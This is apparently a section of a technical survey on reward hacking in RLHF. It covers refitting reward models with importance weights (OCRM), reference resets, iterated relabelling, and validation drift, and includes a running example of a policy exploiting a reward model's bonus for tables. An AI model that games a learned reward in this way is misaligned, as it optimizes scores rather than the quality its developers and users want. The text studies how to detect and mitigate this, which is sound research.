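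Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unfamiliarity in whole responses. They train a reward model to compress each response into an internal representation that keeps only what matters for preferences. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers among these representations, and the method penalizes the policy for producing such outliers. Because it compares whole responses, it could detect an unusual combination of ordinary tokens.

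However, Miao and colleagues measure how far a response is from those of the supervised fine-tuned model, which is normally the KL reference. In the running example, a tenth of that model's answers contain tables, so a response with a table would not stand out much, even though labellers had hardly seen any. Measuring the distance from the labelled responses instead would base the penalty on the feedback data.

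No independent replication of BSPO appears to have been published. The most similar recent method is CALIF, from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). It uses sampled responses to define a range of acceptable likelihoods, and making that range somewhat narrower or wider changed the results little. On IFBench, a test of whether models obey precise instructions, ordinary training with β = 0.05 preserved the original response quality but raised the rate of satisfied instructions only from 22.22 to 23.00. CALIF achieved larger gains at similar quality and remained effective without a KL penalty. In that setting, keeping responses within an acceptable range worked better than penalizing distance from the reference. But a program checked whether responses followed the instructions, so the experiment does not test whether staying within preference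 data keeps a learned reward model accurate.

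## Refitting the reward model and moving the reference

A support constraint keeps the policy within the range of responses that the old feedback covers. A developer can instead let the policy move beyond that range and try to refit the reward model to match, either by reweighting the old labels or by collecting new ones. Many such methods also move the reference policy, so KL measures distance from a different model at each stage.

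### Why the best fit changes as the policy moves

A reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so its best fit depends on the distribution of responses it is fitted to. Ackermann and colleagues proposed Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM) in 2025 to keep that fit up to date as the policy's responses change.

Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and get worse after that. A crude reward model scores each answer by multiplying its length by a constant. If every labelled answer has between 100 and 200 words, the longer of any two is better, so the best constant is positive. If training then pushes the policy to write 400 to 500 words, the best constant for its answers is negative. A million more labels on short answers would not change the original fit. A more flexible model could represent both the rise and the fall in quality, but it would need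 data on long answers to learn the fall.

Ackermann and colleagues conclude that in ordinary RLHF, the reward model is fitted to the right distribution only until the first policy update. After that, the scores and the policy updates both come from a model fitted to the wrong distribution. Even with unlimited labels and training, RLHF may not reach the best policy.

### Giving old labels new weights

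Importance weighting estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, by multiplying each sample by its density ratio. OCRM applies it to the reward model's training loss. If the supervised model π_ref wrote both responses in a labelled pair, the pair's weight is

w = [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The frequency of the prompt and the labeller's probability of choosing y_w cancel, on the assumption that neither has changed. Suppose the supervised model writes tables in 10% of its answers and the policy now does so in 50%. The weights turn the old pairs into the mix that the policy would produce:

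| Pair | Share of labelled pairs | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables | 1% | 25 | 25% |
| A table and prose | 18% | 2.8 | 50% |
| Two prose answers | 81% | 0.31 | 25% |

This needs no new labels, but it can only reweight responses that labellers saw. If tables make up 0.01% of the labelled responses, 10,000 pairs contain about two that set a table against prose. Those two pairs would each have a weight of 2,500 and the rest 0.25, so two people's choices would supply two thirds of the total weight. If the data contained no tables, every pair would have the same weight, and the reward model would extrapolate to tables exactly as before.

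The paper's error bound contains the same problem. With N labelled pairs, the refitted model's loss on the policy's distribution exceeds the best possible loss by at most

W · (4R + C · √(2 log(2/δ)/N))

with probability 1 − δ. Here W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and R measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise. The paper's language experiments use 278,496 pairs, which makes the square root 0.005 at 95% confidence. A largest weight of 25 is therefore tolerable. For long text the weights can be far larger. If a policy is 18 nats from the supervised model, as one of the summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues was, a typical pair of its responses has a weight of about e^36, or 4 × 10¹⁵.

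The method also requires the probability of each labelled response under the model that wrote it. A team can compute this if it sampled the responses itself, but usually can't if it downloaded preference data from many sources. Ackermann and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Importance weights worked without modification in a small test, where each action was a point on a plane and the reward model had only four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model became less accurate and true reward started to decline. Refitting the model with importance weights made it accurate again near the current policy. Three rounds of this brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stopped improving.

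### Training in stages

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would be too slow for a language model, so OCRM works in stages. It trains the policy on 100,000 samples, refits the reward model with weights for the current policy, and then continues training the policy. Each time the reward model changes, OCRM also resets PPO's critic and the optimizer's internal state.

Ackermann and colleagues move the KL reference to the current policy when they refit the reward model, because they expect the refitted model to be more accurate in the region around that policy. A KL penalty toward the supervised model would pull the policy away from that region.

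They tested the method mainly on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to supply the labels and judge the results. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against the dataset's own summaries rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with three stages, averaged over three seeds. In single runs, it rose from 47.3% to 75.4% for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 64.9% to 79.8% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Gains on a chatbot task were only 3 or 4 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO on the same number of samples.

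### What produced the gain

OCRM changes several things at once. The paper separates some of them in runs with a single seed:

| Training of the 1-billion-parameter model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the reference moved, original reward model | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference without changing the reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for two-stage OCRM. The 1.1-point difference is well within the variation between seeds (the standard deviation for the two-stage method was 2.9 points). The three-stage method did 4.2 points better than moving the reference alone, which is more suggestive, but that result comes from a single run.

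The weights were almost uniform. Ackermann and colleagues raise each weight to the power η = 0.001 to reduce variance, so a pair that is e^100 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model gets a weight of only e^0.1, or 1.11. They also replace the denominator of the ratio with a mixture of 90% old distribution and 10% new, which keeps the ratio from exceeding 10. With both steps, the largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or 1.002. Pairs that the policy has become less likely to write can lose more weight, but even a log ratio of −100 gives a weight of 0.90.

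If the weights were doing the work, stronger ones might be expected to help, at least until their variance became a problem. Another set of two-stage runs varied η without the mixture step:

| η | Weight at a log ratio of 100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.11 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.35 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

PPO scored 64.4% in this comparison. Every setting beat it, but the win rate shows no trend with η, and differences of 4 points between neighbouring settings look like noise.

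The paper lacks the most informative control, which is refitting the reward model at each stage with every weight equal to 1. A second training run on the same labels can produce a reward model with somewhat different mistakes, so the policy may lose whatever it had gained by exploiting the first model's quirks. This effect alone might explain the extra points in the three-stage run. The experiments are good evidence that the whole procedure works on these tasks and that moving the reference accounts for much of the benefit, but weak evidence that importance weighting corrected the reward model, because the weighting hardly changed the training data at the published settings.

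### Reference resets

Moving the reference without changing the reward model is called a reference reset. ProRL, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, used resets to keep the KL penalty from dominating the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of resets with a learned reward model in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

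In theory, resets should achieve nothing that a smaller β could not. Each stage multiplies the probabilities of the previous policy by exp(r/β) and rescales them. If every stage reaches its optimum, the policy after k stages is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)^k = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/(β/k))

which is the solution of a single run with β/k and the original reference.

The proxy scores roughly agreed with this. A run with β = 0.3 and resets every 200 steps reached about the same reward-model score after 1,200 steps as a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. But the gold score was clearly higher with resets. No fixed β matched them in the 1-billion-parameter experiments. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/k at stage k, which has the same theoretical optimum at every stage, helped but also fell short. Win rates on the summarization task were as follows:

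| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Since the optima coincide, any explanation must concern the path training takes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues propose that resets lead to flatter maxima, which are policies whose score barely drops when their parameters change slightly. They argue that a policy exploiting the reward model often sits on a sharp peak, where odd details earn a response a high score and very similar responses score much lower. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, at least one of those scores must be wrong.

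Their measurements on Pythia 1B fit this account. At the start of each stage, the reward rose and the gradient grew. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the maximum became flatter, and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell. Longer stages gave better results, which also fits, because the gradient shrinks only late in a stage. The team also tried penalizing the size of the gradient directly, with no KL penalty. On a chatbot task with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gave a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a fixed reference and 49.2% for resets.

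That result supports the idea that flatness matters, but resets do not help in every setting. On the chatbot task, they were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two. Resets also gave DPO no consistent benefit in the summarization experiments. The team suggests this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

The proof behind the account covers continuous actions, not text, and it does not rule out flat maxima where the reward model is wrong. For example, the reward model that gives every table 5 points too many gives the same bonus however the table is worded, so a policy that writes only tables can reach a broad, flat maximum. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient penalty could favour such a region and that a small gradient would then be falsely reassuring, but they did not see this happen.

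### Leaving the tested region in small steps

Resets are risky because they allow the policy to keep moving without any new evidence that the evaluator is right. Take the running example, in which the reference writes tables 10% of the time, the feedback contains almost none, and β is 2.28. Each stage multiplies the odds of a table by nine. If the developer keeps the same reward model and resets the reference after every stage, training goes like this:

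| Stage | Share of tables | KL from the current reference | KL from the original reference | KL from the feedback data | Mean error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3.91 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.37 | 1.76 | 7.96 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.07 | 2.21 | 9.03 | 4.9 |

The KL that training penalizes gets smaller at each stage, while the scores become almost as wrong as they can be. PPO's limit on individual updates has a similar weakness, because it doesn't limit their total. Logging KL from the original model would at least show the total movement, but the 2.2 nats at the third stage is also too small to cause much alarm.

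In the published experiments, a gold model showed that true quality was rising. Without one, a developer would see the reward-model score rise and the KL stay small whether or not true quality was rising. Refitting on the old labels does not help distinguish the two cases if those labels contain no information about tables.

Retraining the reward model on fresh responses does not help either without new judgements of them. Ackermann and colleagues compared OCRM with an earlier method that samples ten responses from the current policy, groups them by meaning, treats one from the largest group as preferred, and retrains the reward model on these invented labels. On the summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied widely between seeds.

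### New labels on the current policy's responses

Asking people to compare the current policy's outputs moves μ but does not require moving the reference. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses an online procedure in which each round uses feedback on the latest policy's outputs, but every update remains relative to the original reference.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured the effect of repeating RLHF for four rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The team then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it.

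After one round, the gold scores of policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model fell below zero. After four rounds, gold scores stayed positive at the same distances. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained in every variant. Within each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores were most similar while the policy's output resembled the newly labelled responses. They diverged again as the policy moved further, so each batch of labels extended the region of accurate scores by only a limited distance.

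Part of the improvement comes from having more labels. The best strategy was to train each reward model on all the data collected so far, which by the fourth round meant four times as many comparisons as in the first. But a reward model trained only on the newest batch also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first reward model. Labels on recent responses are therefore more useful than the same number of labels on the supervised model's responses.

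Old comparisons also remain useful because the newest batch may contain few pairs that set a table against prose. If the policy in the running example writes tables 98.8% of the time, only 2.4% of pairs drawn from it are of this kind. Training on them would mostly improve how the reward model ranks one table against another, not how it judges whether to use a table at all. Pairing one response from the policy with one from the original reference would raise the share to 89%. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect this kind of comparison for agents in simulated environments. They use the preferences to correct a hand-written reward, and need substantially fewer of them than methods that learn a reward from scratch.

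Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the supervised model. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy could not recover once that policy had overoptimized, even with fresh labels, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. These runs also measured KL from their new starting point, but that probably made little difference, because with β at 0.0001 the KL penalty for a divergence of 200 nats is only 0.02 points.

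Repeatedly optimizing a policy against the reward model and then retraining the reward model may not converge. The process would be stable if retraining gave back the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues note that the standard proof of convergence requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's output, which PPO does not ensure. At their β, a change of 0.001 in the difference between two responses' scores multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing one over the other by e^10, or about 22,000.

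### How often to relabel, and at what cost

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared labelling frequencies. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 comparisons, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate the human choices. In one version, they collected all the labels on the starting model's responses. In another, they relabelled and retrained from scratch every 25,600 comparisons, and in a third, they updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64.

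More frequent updates helped. The best version also used an ensemble of 100 small networks to estimate the reward model's uncertainty. From 16 responses to each prompt, it selected for labeling the pair for which the networks' predictions of the choice varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the all-at-once version's results with 200,000. The team projects a 1,000-fold reduction in the labels needed at a million labels, but this extends a fitted curve well beyond the data. The team also used the simulator to evaluate the results, as one would use a gold model.

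Frequent relabelling takes a lot of compute if each round retrains the reward models from scratch on all the data so far. Eight rounds of 25,600 comparisons produce about 205,000 labels, but the reward models process about 920,000 training examples in total. Halving the interval between rounds nearly doubles that total for the same number of labels. Asghari and colleagues avoid this retraining by adjusting the existing models after each batch. Their KL reference is a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, so it moves forward as new feedback arrives.

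In the team's tests, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even though fresh labels kept arriving. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented the collapse.

Another way to save labels is to have people label only some of the comparisons. *AERO* (2026) uses an ensemble of reward models and requests a label when they disagree. When they agree, it uses their shared preference to train the policy but never the reward models, because training them on their own outputs would gradually corrupt them. Labellers therefore never see the comparisons that every model gets wrong.

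The labels these methods save are simulated. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one GPU for four rounds of a single configuration, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model. Neither figure includes the time people would take to read the responses, which is the main expense for long or technical answers.

### Moving the validation data

The team also has to update the validation distribution ν. A test set from the first round still measures accuracy on the first policy's responses, even if the team has retrained the reward model many times since.

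*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) documents such a failure in a chat model that its developers improved over successive public versions. They compared versions in live experiments on users, and most versions increased engagement. Version 11, for example, raised one measure of engagement breadth by 4.5% and one measure of engagement depth by 18.2%. The reward model trained on user traffic gave version 12 a win rate above 70%, but engagement fell in the live test. The developers concluded that the policy had overfitted to the traffic used to train that reward model. Engagement is not the same as quality, but it was the developers' target, and the reward model's win rate gave no indication that it would fall.

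Holding back part of every new batch for testing, as Meta did for Llama 2, keeps ν close to recent policies if the team reports each round's results separately. Older test pairs are worth keeping if each round restarts from the supervised model, because the policy will produce similar text again during training. The last batch of labels still comes from the policy before the final round of optimization, so testing the evaluator on the finished policy requires one more batch, held out from training.
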